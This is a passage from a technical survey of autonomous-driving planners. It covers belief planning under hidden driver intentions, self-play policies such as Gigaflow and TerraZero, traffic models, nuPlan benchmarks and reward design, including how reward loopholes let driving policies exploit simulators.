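The result is accurate only if the probabilities used to compute it are. If drivers at this merge often slow for other reasons, so that the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the host would still compute a belief of 0.985 after three observations. The observations would justify only 0.77, and going would be worth −3.8. The calculation also assumes that each observation is new evidence. A camera that takes ten frames per second records one tap on the brake in several frames, and a program that counted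 each frame separately would reach 0.985 in a third of a second.

Setting the value of waiting at 0 assumes that the host gives up the gap by waiting. If the gap stays open, waiting is worth more because the host can look again. At the start, going at once is worth −9.5, while a plan to watch three times and go only if the car slows every time is worth 0.5 × 0.8³ − 20 × 0.5 × 0.2³, or about 0.18. Only a planner that accounts for what it will learn later gets this small gain.

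### Planning over beliefs

Sunberg and colleagues tested such a planner on a four-lane freeway. The host starts in the rightmost lane and has to reach the leftmost one quickly, without making anyone brake hard. Every 0.75 seconds, it chooses from up to ten actions, which combine a change of speed with a change of lane.

The drivers' settings are continuous numbers, so the program represents its belief about each driver with up to 1,000 particles, each a guess at that driver's settings. After every step, it runs each guess through the driving formulas and compares the predicted speed with the car's actual speed. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted well and draws the next set in proportion to the weights.

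To choose an action, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, the same family of method as AlphaGo's. Each simulated run draws a new particle for every driver and plays the future out as though those settings were true. The search accounts for future observations by grouping runs that have produced the same actions and observations into one branch of the tree. The program can therefore choose different actions for timid and aggressive drivers only after their cars have moved differently. Until then, an action scores well only if it works out across the drivers who are still plausible.

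Two planners served as reference points for the results. One received every driver's true settings, and the other, the baseline, assumed that every driver was average. At a rate of 0.5 hard brakes per run, not having the true settings made the baseline take 9.0 seconds longer to reach the left lane, twice as long as the planner that had them.

How much of the gap the belief planner closed depended on how strongly the drivers' traits were correlated. When each trait varied independently, so that a driver who liked to go fast was no more likely to follow closely, the belief planner closed about half the gap, while a planner that relied on its single best guess did little better than the baseline. When aggressiveness alone determined all the other traits, both planners closed the gap completely. Cars spend most of their time near their preferred speed, so that speed is easy to estimate, but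 it helps predict how a driver will react to a lane change only if the two are correlated. When the traits were partly correlated, at 0.75, the planners still closed most of the gap.

The 2020 study changed the task to three lane changes within 1,000 meters and counted a run as unsafe if any car braked hard or slowed below 15 m/s. It compared several ways of handling the missing information, and their mistakes differed.

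- The planner that assumed average drivers reached the left lane often but caused many unsafe situations.
- Another planner treated each driver's temperament as random and redrew it at every step, so that watching a car taught it nothing. It could be very safe, but it never reached the goal in more than 80% of runs.
- A planner that averaged its belief into one estimated driver usually did better than both, though it was still overconfident.
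- A method called QMDP weighed all the plausible drivers but assumed that their true settings would become known after the next step.
- The full belief planner, POMCPOW, made no such assumption.

Compared with the first two, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. It beat QMDP only in some cases. QMDP's assumption gives it no reason to act just to gain information, for example by edging toward a lane to test whether the driver there makes room. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the freeway task never required such a test. I expect POMCPOW's advantage over QMDP to be larger at a tight merge, where testing other drivers is often the only way to learn anything.

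These results come from favorable conditions. The planner used the same driving formulas as the simulated drivers and knew how their settings were distributed. When the team gave it a wrong assumption about how driver traits are correlated, performance did not drop abruptly, which suggests the planner can tolerate that kind of error. That test does not show how it would handle drivers who do not follow the formulas. Collisions were also impossible, because the simulated drivers always stopped in time and the program removed any action that would lead to a crash, so the studies measure hard braking and slow driving rather than crashes.

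These planners search afresh at every step and do not learn from experience. In the 2020 study, one decision took up to 1,000 simulated runs. Bouton and colleagues combined the idea with RL in a merging agent that maintains a belief about how cooperative the other drivers are and uses it as an input to the learned policy. The agent reached fewer deadlocks than online planning methods.

### Road users behind obstacles

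The same update works for a car that may not exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car is approaching behind a hedge, and that if it is there, the host has a 70% chance of seeing it after creeping forward. If the host creeps forward and sees nothing, the chance that a car is there falls to 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9), or about 3%. QMDP undervalues actions like creeping forward that gather information.

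Engineers call moving the car to get a better view active perception. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* raises two objections to it. First, expert drivers typically hold their intended path at a blocked intersection, so a car that swerves for a better view drives inconsistently. Second, one version of the method, which treats the hidden car as an opponent in a zero-sum game, handles only one other vehicle at a time. The zero-sum game also assumes that the hidden driver is as hostile as possible.

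Most planners for these situations work with imagined road users instead. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) generates many plausible but deliberately dangerous scenes in which someone is hidden in the blocked area, then trains a network on them to produce a risk map, which gives a level of danger for each place and moment. The planner can then slow down beside a van without predicting who, if anyone, is behind it. Using the map takes less computation than using a full belief, but the map averages over the possibilities, so the planner can't prepare one response for a child and another for a cyclist. Because the training scenes are all dangerous, the map is also a poor guide to how often someone steps out, and a planner that treated its danger levels as accurate would probably drive too slowly.

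Researchers have applied RL to intersections with blocked views since at least 2018, the date of the earliest such study cited in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) addresses the problem more directly with a roadside unit that monitors everyone at the intersection, but this approach depends on communication.

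### Networks with memory

The belief is computed from the history of observations, so a policy network that keeps a useful summary of that history could in principle act as well as one with an explicit belief. A recurrent network stores this summary in an internal state h, which it updates at each step from the previous state and the new observation: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

For the merge, the network needs only one number, h, the logarithm of the odds that the driver will yield, which starts at 0. Each time the car slows, the network adds ln 4, about 1.39, and each time it doesn't, the network subtracts the same amount. The host goes when h exceeds ln 20, about 3.0. Two observations of the car slowing give 2.77 and three give 4.16, so this network makes the same decisions as the table. Training would have to discover this simple rule from rewards alone.

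Memory matters more when road users disappear from view. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and stays there, the current observation no longer includes them, and a policy without memory would drive as if they had never been there.

OpenAI Five, which had a large recurrent layer, is still the best evidence for memory at scale. According to Di and Shi, some driving networks that imitate human car-following take a time series of speeds and gaps as input. This is a simpler, fixed-length form of memory. The strongest recent self-play driving planners use no memory.

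There are practical reasons to leave memory out of the policy. A recurrent network has to train on sequences in order, which makes it harder to use the common shortcut of discarding individual moments from which the policy would learn little. A network that learns to infer driver types from the simulator's mix of drivers may also misjudge real drivers, and it cannot detect that the mix has changed.

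### Policies without memory, trained under noise

Gigaflow is a simulator in which one network learns by controlling every road user at once. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a feed-forward policy, which computes each action from the present observation alone. To compensate, they added noise during training to what each agent observes about itself and to how vehicles respond to their controls, and they randomly dropped 40% of the road-edge points and half of the lane points from the policy's input.

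The other drivers are unpredictable too. Each agent has its own mix of priorities, which the other agents don't know. Some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a rare few drive against traffic. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The aim is a defensive driver that can stay safe without other drivers' cooperation.

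*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the company Applied Intuition, also trains a feed-forward policy by self-play, but with a smaller set of inputs.

| | Gigaflow | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | The nearest 20 within 200 m | The nearest 20 within 50 m |
| What the policy receives about each | Position, heading, velocity, size | Position, heading, speed, size, type |
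| Their acceleration | No | Off by default |
| Their goals and driving styles | No | No |
| Road layout | 80 lane points within 200 m and 80 nearby road-edge points | 200 nearby road segments |
| The host's own route | Goal, up to three waypoints and driving distances to the goal | One goal, hidden for 30% of vehicles in training |
| Noise on observations in training | Yes | Off by default |
| Occlusion | Not modeled explicitly | Not listed among the default inputs; optional random dropout of road users |

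An oncoming car at 15 m/s enters TerraZero's 50-meter observation range about three seconds before it reaches the host. Gigaflow's 200-meter range gives about 13 seconds of warning, provided that the car is among the nearest 20 agents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that this cap of 20, in scenes with up to 150 agents, prepares the policy for limited visibility. But the cap is a crude substitute for occlusion because it removes distant cars, whereas a parked van can hide even the nearest pedestrian.

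In TerraZero, some of the cars around the learning agents follow the IDM with default, assertive or cautious settings, and a car may switch settings within an episode. A belief that assumed each driver's temperament was fixed would be wrong about a car that switched. Sunberg and colleagues noted this limitation in their own work, since real drivers also change their behavior over time.

A policy without memory can still treat drivers differently, because the current state reflects much of what they did earlier. In the merge example, a policy whose only input was "the car is slowing now" would stay at a belief of 0.8 and never merge. But if the car has slowed at 2 m/s² for three steps of 0.75 seconds, it is now 4.5 m/s slower and the gap ahead of it has grown. A policy that receives speeds and positions can respond to both changes.

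A policy occasionally benefits from having no memory. Gigaflow's traffic lights stay red for at most ten seconds, but its policy still waits properly at the much longer red lights in some benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive. A policy that could track how long a light had been red might have learned to treat it as broken after ten seconds.

### Do the benchmarks test hidden information?

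Both policies score highly on nuPlan val14, TerraZero at 94.19 and Gigaflow at 93.8, although TerraZero has a quarter of Gigaflow's viewing distance and by default trains without noise. This suggests that distant cars and noisy observations have little influence on the score, but the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one input.

The benchmark's design makes that plausible. In its reactive version, the surrounding cars follow the IDM along the center of a lane, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note makes their behavior less diverse. These cars slow when something is in their path, and they have no hidden willingness to yield for a policy to discover. Scenarios in nuPlan and in Waymax, a similar simulator built on Waymo's recordings, last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 meters, so a policy has few chances to benefit from memory.

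The recordings do leave some information hidden from the policy. The Gigaflow paper notes that they contain occlusion, wrong or missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment, and it counts the policy's success as evidence that it generalizes to real sensor errors. The paper's analysis of the policy's failures weakens that evidence. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Nine involved impossible starting positions or sensor errors, with a road user appearing inside the host's own outline. Four involved pedestrians who replayed their recorded steps and walked into the car. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light. No policy could have avoided the first nine, so they don't show how well a planner copes with missing information. Only the two red-light cases look like tests of anticipating another driver.

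A simulation built from recorded data also leaves out any road user the recording car never detected. If the car missed a cyclist behind a van, a planner that passes the van too fast receives no penalty.

InterPlan is a more demanding benchmark that rewrites nuPlan scenes to add jaywalkers, accident sites and lane changes in dense traffic. Wu and colleagues report a score of 70.87 for TerraZero on the standard set of 80 scenarios, well ahead of other planners. On the larger set of 335, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route, its weakest component. The 2020 freeway planner that learned nothing from watching other cars had the same pattern of driving safely but often failing to finish. Hidden intentions may be part of the reason here too, although a blocked lane can also hold up a planner with perfect predictions of other road users.

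Researchers could settle the question with the method of the freeway studies. They would train a second policy that also receives the hidden variables, such as the other drivers' settings and the road users behind obstacles, and compare the two policies' scores on val14. If the second policy scored no higher, the benchmark would not be testing whether a planner can cope without that information.

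## Training one vehicle among simulated human drivers

A simulator can reveal a driver's hidden settings because a programmer chose them. When only one vehicle learns, everything its policy learns about people comes from those choices.

### One learner in a fixed world

A training episode begins when the simulator loads a scene, often a few seconds of recorded traffic, and puts the host vehicle in it. At each step the policy chooses an action, a simple model of vehicle motion moves the host, a separate traffic model moves everyone else, and the reward formula scores the result. The episode ends at a crash, at the goal or when time runs out. After many episodes the algorithm updates the policy but leaves the traffic model unchanged.

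Learning is easier when the simulated drivers follow fixed policies than when they are learning too. But the traffic model helps determine the MDP's transition probabilities, so changing it changes the problem, and the best policy under one traffic model may do poorly under another.

In an early version of this loop, described in *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (2018), Tram, Jansson and colleagues trained a car to cross one or two intersections among up to four others with hand-written drivers. The simulator randomly assigned each of those drivers to never slow for crossing traffic, always give way, or slow without stopping. The trained car observed positions, speeds and accelerations, but not which behavior each driver had been assigned. It could keep its speed, stop before the intersection or keep its distance from one chosen car.

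Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in state s. If the action earned reward r and led to state s′, training moves the estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Tram and colleagues also needed experience replay, which trains on random samples from a store of past steps. Without it, their best policy crossed successfully in 53% of runs, compared with 98% for the full method.

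The full method, which included a memory layer, produced a policy that collided in 0.85% of runs, compared with 1.75% for the version without memory. That version succeeded in 87.5% of runs and ran out of time in nearly 11%. Memory cut these timeouts by more than nine percentage points. However, the test drivers had the same three temperaments as the training drivers, and Tram and colleagues say the result should not be considered human-like.

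### The Intelligent Driver Model

Most hand-written traffic today follows the IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s* is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance vT that the car covers in T seconds, and an extra margin when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. Typical values are v₀ = 120 km/h, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.6 s, a = 0.73 m/s² and b = 1.67 m/s².

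A driver following a steady line of cars at 40.5 km/h (11.25 m/s) has a closing speed of zero, so the desired gap is 2 + 11.25 × 1.6 = 20 m. The actual gap settles where the acceleration is zero, at 20/√(1 − 0.013), or about 20.1 m. At 100 km/h the desired gap is 46 m, but the car settles 65 m back because it is already near its preferred speed, where the formula gives little acceleration for closing up.

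If the host cuts in 10 meters ahead of that first driver at the same speed, the desired gap is twice the actual one, and the driver brakes at 0.73 × (4 + 0.013 − 1), about 2.2 m/s². If the host leaves only 5 meters, the formula gives 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. The IDM brakes this hard by design. When a driver approaches a standing obstacle and needs twice the comfortable deceleration to stop in time, the model applies about four times the comfortable rate. Treiber and colleagues list the absence of accidents as an advantage of their model.

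The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is adequate for studying jams. Its developers simulated identical cars in a single lane, varied only the desired time gap T, and reproduced the main kinds of congestion they had measured. This is good evidence about how drivers behave in aggregate, but hardly evidence about whether a particular driver will let another in. The formula does not cover that unless someone adds a rule like Bouton and colleagues' cooperation level. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, call the IDM cars in nuPlan unrealistically passive.

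### Replaying recorded traffic

Log replay avoids the need to model human driving by having every other road user repeat the recorded movements of a real one. Their behavior is realistic as long as the host does roughly what the recorded car did.

If the host brakes where the human kept going, the car behind follows its fixed path and drives into it. If the host gets ahead of the human, objects can appear abruptly in front of it, because the recording contains only what the original car's sensors had picked up by then. Dauner and colleagues call replayed traffic excessively aggressive, the opposite of their complaint about the IDM. Short scenes reduce these problems because the host has only a few seconds to depart from the recording.

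The recording can also leak the human driver's decisions to the policy. The last recorded position is a natural goal for the policy, but if the human stopped at a red light, that position lies just before the light, and a policy that drives there and halts will appear to obey the signal. In other scenes the endpoint reveals that the human yielded. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) describe this leak in *V-Max*, an open framework for training driving policies. They replace the recorded endpoint with routes reconstructed from the lane map, which continue past that endpoint.

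### Traffic models learned from recordings

A network can instead learn from recordings how road users move, and then respond to whatever the host does. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and Feng, 2024) treats driving the way a language model treats text. It cuts recorded motion into short pieces, builds a fixed vocabulary of them, and trains a transformer to predict each road user's next piece. In simulation, the model picks a half-second piece for every road user at once, then predicts again from the new positions. Trained only on nuPlan recordings, SMART scored 0.72 for realism on Waymo recordings in the Sim Agents Challenge. Another entry, VBD, took second place in the 2024 round (*MDG*, 2025). It generates all the trajectories together by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

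These models are only modestly more realistic than the IDM. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran several traffic models on 1,000 busy scenes and scored them with the 2024 competition's measure. The actual recordings scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, the IDM 0.67 and random motion 0.41. The IDM scored lower mostly because its speeds and accelerations were less realistic.

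SMART learns by behavior cloning and, like other models trained that way, tends to drift. When Distelzweig and colleagues let it drive the host vehicle, it left the road more often than any other planner in their comparison. Recordings also contain very few people reacting to a car that cuts in 5 meters ahead, and an RL policy is likely to try such cut-ins. Wu and colleagues write in the TerraZero paper that most learned traffic either does not respond to the host or responds less as a simulation goes on, which makes it less suitable for training.

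Computation is a further obstacle, since a network has to move every car at every step. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and added a step that selects agents according to their interactions, partly to keep the computation manageable. They report more diverse and human-like traffic than the IDM produces.

### Closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives a planner a recorded scene and measures how far its proposed path is from the one the human took. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions move the host, and it has to deal with the situation that results. Dauner and colleagues found that planners that did better in open-loop tests tended to do worse in closed-loop ones. A small network that received the center line of its route and its own motion, but no information about other traffic, got the best open-loop score in their comparison,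 86 out of 100. It scored 54 in closed-loop driving among reactive cars. The plain IDM, used as a planner, scored 38 in the open-loop test and 77 in the closed-loop one.

They also defined val14, the test that most later papers report. It contains 1,118 recorded scenes from 14 types of situation, with up to 100 of each. A scene's score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or making no progress. An at-fault collision with a vehicle reduces the scene's score to zero, so an average of 92 could mean slightly imperfect driving in every scene, or zero in eight scenes out of a hundred and full marks in the rest.

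| | nuPlan | Waymax | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Recorded city driving | Recorded driving from Waymo's public dataset | Synthetic towns |
| What the simulator provides | Positions, speeds and map, without errors | The same | Rendered camera images and other sensor data |
| Other traffic | Replay, or IDM along lane centers | Replay, or IDM along the recorded paths | Mostly simple rules |
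| Speed | Hundreds of times slower than Waymax or worse | About 319,000 agent steps per second on one server GPU | Tens of frames per second |

The last row explains much of the field's history. Charraut and colleagues note that nuPlan's 2023 competition had no environment for RL training, and its organizers concluded that learned planners could not compete with simple rules. CARLA did allow RL, and a system that combined RL with supervised pretraining won the first CARLA competition. But rendering images is slow, and RL alone gives too weak a training signal for the large networks that perception requires.

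In Waymax's own reactive traffic, a car that reaches the end of its recorded path continues in a straight line, even if the road curves. Parked cars start at the end of their paths, so they drive off across the map. Charraut and colleagues left this mode out of their experiments.

### PDM-Closed, the planner to beat

The winner of the 2023 nuPlan competition was mostly rule-based. Its driving component, PDM-Closed, takes the center line of the route and uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate plans, one for each combination of five target speeds and three sideways offsets. It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, then scores the outcomes and follows the best plan. If that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

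The planner from Dauner and colleagues scored 92 in reactive traffic and 93 in replayed traffic, while the best learned planner in their study scored 72 and 73. Removing the forecast of other cars lowered its reactive score to 86, and removing the sideways offsets instead lowered it to 89, so no single component accounts for the result.

| Planner | Main method | val14 score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
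| IDM | Rules | 77.33 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation | 83.31 |
| DriveMLP | RL, one learning vehicle | 86.51 |
| CaRL | RL with a simple reward | 90.60 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.13 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.19 |

DriveMLP's score was reported by Canevaro and colleagues, and the others come from Wu and colleagues' comparison in the TerraZero paper. In the same test, recorded human paths replayed by a tracking controller score 82.05. They score lower than PDM-Closed because they cannot respond to IDM cars that are no longer where the real cars were, not because people drive worse.

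PDM-Closed benefits somewhat from the test's design, because its internal scoring closely resembles the nuPlan metric and the surrounding traffic follows the same formula as its own plans. The shared formula can't be the main reason for its success, since PDM-Closed does just as well in replayed traffic. More importantly, PDM-Closed scores 92 on val14 without ever changing lanes, so val14 seldom requires a driver to negotiate for space. On the harder InterPlan benchmark, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports a score of 42 for PDM-Closed, the best among the planners tested. With jaywalkers, it did worse than the plain IDM.

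A learned planner therefore has to score at least 92 on val14 to match a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions, and a higher score does not show whether the learned planner can do anything harder.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led from Waymo, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, maximizes the sum of two terms:

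E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first term is the policy's return in simulation, and the second is larger when the policy gives high probability to the recorded drivers' actions. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the policy in ordinary scenes, but in rare scenes, where there is little data, the policy is guided mostly by the reward. The reward could therefore be a very simple penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road edge. The RL algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions, with a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice.

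Most driving is uneventful, so the team trained a classifier to predict which ten-second scenes would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again. They then trained the driving policy on the hardest 10% of scenes and tested it on several levels of difficulty. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance driven, relative to the human |
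|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL, imitation practiced in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC, reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the best imitation method. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, as expected when the reward doesn't include progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety. The policy trained on reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, and it was the slowest by far.

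All the other traffic was replayed from logs, which affects the comparison. Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures by cause, 40 from each method. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, the host had departed from the recording and a replayed car ran into it, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. MGAIL had more failures caused by its own driving, with 16 sideswipes to BC-SAC's 8 and 8 departures from the road to BC-SAC's 2. The imitation term also helps by keeping the host close enough to the recording for the replayed traffic to remain believable. The team still listed reactive traffic among the next steps.

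### V-Max and reinforcement learning against replay

Three years later, Charraut and colleagues dropped the human data from the training objective and got a stronger result with much less computation. Their V-Max adds training tools to Waymax, and they trained their best policy with SAC alone in 36 hours on a single mid-range GPU. The policy observes the eight nearest road users, the five nearest traffic lights, the road boundaries and ten points along its route. Each scene lasts nine seconds, the first of which is replayed, and ends early if the vehicle collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. "Accuracy" is the share of scenes in which none of these happens.

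| | Accuracy | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 98.06% | 0.56% | 0.49% |
| SAC | 97.44% | 1.74% | 1.17% |
| BC-SAC | 96.61% | 2.16% | 1.46% |
| PDM-Closed | 93.40% | 4.70% | 1.11% |
| PPO | 90.75% | 7.81% | 5.57% |
| IDM | 88.20% | 7.50% | 3.25% |
| Behavior cloning | 79.42% | 13.14% | 4.49% |

The team put most of its tuning effort into SAC, so the low scores for PPO and behavior cloning are weak evidence against those methods. SAC leads PDM-Closed by four points of accuracy, but the two have practically the same rate of at-fault collisions. About three of the four points come from collisions that were not the planner's fault, typically a replayed car hitting the host from behind when a real driver would usually have braked. SAC had trained among cars that never brake for it, so it had an incentive to learn to stay out of their way, whereas nobody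 had tuned PDM-Closed for such traffic. A good part of SAC's lead is probably skill at avoiding collisions in log replay.

RL made the policy more robust than behavior cloning did. When the team disturbed the host vehicle's first ten steps on a subset of 294 scenes, SAC's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.5%, while behavior cloning's fell from 84.6% to 35.2%.

Policies scored lower on roads from a dataset they had not trained on. A policy trained on Waymo's recordings scored 97.3% on Waymo but 87.7% on nuPlan, while one trained on nuPlan scored 95.3% on nuPlan but 76.8% on Waymo. Training on both datasets gave 96.2% on Waymo and 95.4% on nuPlan, so most of the loss came from narrow training data. The experiment varied the roads and the recorded drivers, but not how those drivers respond to the host vehicle, because both datasets used replayed traffic.

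### How a policy exploits its traffic

RL reinforces whatever earns reward, whether that is driving well or exploiting a regularity in the traffic model in a way no one intended. If IDM cars always brake for a car that has moved in front of them, cutting in is safe in that simulator, and training will make it more frequent.

The earlier merge, where going was the better choice only if the other driver would yield with a probability above about 85%, shows how a policy can learn the wrong behavior from simulated traffic. A policy trained among drivers who always make room learns to go every time. Suppose that 70% of drivers on a real road would yield. Going then earns −1.6 on average, and waiting earns 0.3. A policy trained on log replay learns to wait, because no replayed car ever slows down in response to the host vehicle. It waits even on a road where 95% of drivers would let it in, although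 going would earn 1.4 on average and waiting only 0.05. Both policies could have excellent scores in the traffic they were trained in.

The most common remedy is to vary the drivers. TerraZero supplements its IDM traffic with jaywalkers, crashed vehicles and cars that run a PDM-Closed-style planner, so that no single trick works on all of them. This helps to the extent that real drivers' behavior falls within the simulated range. If only the IDM's settings vary, every simulated driver still brakes in time.

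Other researchers make some of the traffic hostile. V-Max includes ReGentS, a method that alters a recorded path so that one road user heads for the host, while ruling out collisions that no driver could avoid. In Charraut and colleagues' example, their policy swerves around the attacker and returns to its lane. They give no success rate, because the method does not apply to most scenes, such as those where the host is waiting at a red light or has nobody near it. *WorldOcc* (2026) trains two kinds of simulated driver. The normal kind imitates recordings, and the adversarial kind learns by PPO inside the simulator, since the recordings contain too little dangerous driving to imitate. Hostile drivers expose a policy's weaknesses, but training with too many of them will probably make it timid, for much the same reason as training on replay does.

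A third option is to let copies of the policy drive the other cars, as in self-play. The designer then doesn't have to write a driver model, but the copies don't necessarily drive like people either.

Researchers should at least test a policy in traffic from a different model than the one used in training. Distelzweig and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose. Even the score of PDM-Closed, which is not trained and so cannot overfit to one kind of traffic, varied on the same 1,000 scenes, from 30 among cars driven by SMART to 24 among IDM cars and 21 among replayed cars.

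## Rewards, rare crashes and safety constraints

The traffic model determines what happens after the host cuts in, and the reward determines whether that outcome counts as a success in training. Go's rules define the score, but for driving, someone has to choose what to count and how much weight to give each item.

### A typical weighted reward

Most driving rewards are weighted sums. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a typical one in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator scores each vehicle every 0.1 seconds.

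| What the vehicle does | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint on its route | +0.25 | Fixed |
| Hits another vehicle at speed v, in m/s | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road at speed v | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses the line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Moves along its lane at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per step | Fixed |

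Two more terms give small rewards for staying near the center of the lane and pointing along it. The simulator sets the weights at random for each vehicle, as Gigaflow does.

Suppose a car traveling at 10 m/s can push into a junction and reach one more waypoint than it would by waiting. Success adds 0.25 to its reward and a crash subtracts 2C, so pushing in has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 0.25/(0.25 + 2C). That threshold is 56% with C = 0.1 and 11% with C = 1. A collision also ends the run for any vehicle whose C is 0.5 or more, so a car with C = 1 and four more waypoints to collect would lose those too, which lowers its threshold from 11% to about 8%. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the car would still accept a crash risk of nearly 8% to save about five seconds, which no sane driver would do.

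Some combinations of weights penalize a hard stop more than a crash. Stopping from 10 m/s at the simulator's hardest braking, 4 m/s², takes 25 steps and incurs a penalty of 0.25 with the highest comfort weight. If the same driver has a collision weight of 0.1, the penalty for hitting the car ahead at full speed is only 0.2. This is useful in background traffic, because some real drivers are careless, but in the host it would be a serious design error. Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum when they test a policy, which makes the penalty for the crash eight times the penalty for the stop.

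### Crashes that score better than parking

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 published papers and could calculate scores for nine. Its first test compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. For example, if a reward gives 100 points for a full route, in proportion to progress, and subtracts 40 for a collision, the car that crashes scores 50 − 40 = 10 and the parked car scores 0.

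The second test is how safe driving has to be before it scores better than parking. With a penalty of 60, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −10 and a successful one scores 100, so driving beats parking if more than one trip in eleven succeeds. On 10-kilometer trips, the break-even point is one crash every 6 km. Raising it to one crash every 100,000 km would take a penalty of a million points, because the car earns 10 points of progress reward per kilometer.

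None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard hardly applies.)

Usually, though, a policy chooses between careful and hasty driving rather than between driving and parking. Even a weak penalty makes crashing worse than arriving, so training will remove crashes that the policy can avoid without losing time. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely takes longer, as it does at a merge.

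*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) still uses such a reward, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. This reward passes the first test, since a crash scores below parking. On the second test, driving scores higher than parking when more than half of all trips succeed.

Low crash penalties are useful early in training, when a policy crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They treat the early values as "shaping", meaning extra rewards that help a policy learn but don't measure what the designer wants. Rewards for staying in the center of the lane are also shaping. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and none of those examined closely kept it separate from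 the real objective. All eight teams that described their method had adjusted the reward weights by trial and error until the driving looked right.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving a minute is worth 33 cents, which would justify a risk of death of about 1 in 35 million. People can debate this weight in public, but the method also requires a price for every other outcome, including frightening a passenger.

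*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the criticism that the field pays too little attention to reward design. It adds that a good reward depends on region, weather and road type, and that the objectives written for conventional modular planners have the same limitations.

### Loopholes and missing terms

Designing a reward by trial and error catches only the errors that the designer notices. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) studied the reward of Roach, a popular RL planner for the CARLA simulator, which rewards the car for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Some policies learned to wait at green lights until they turned red again. Many later stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

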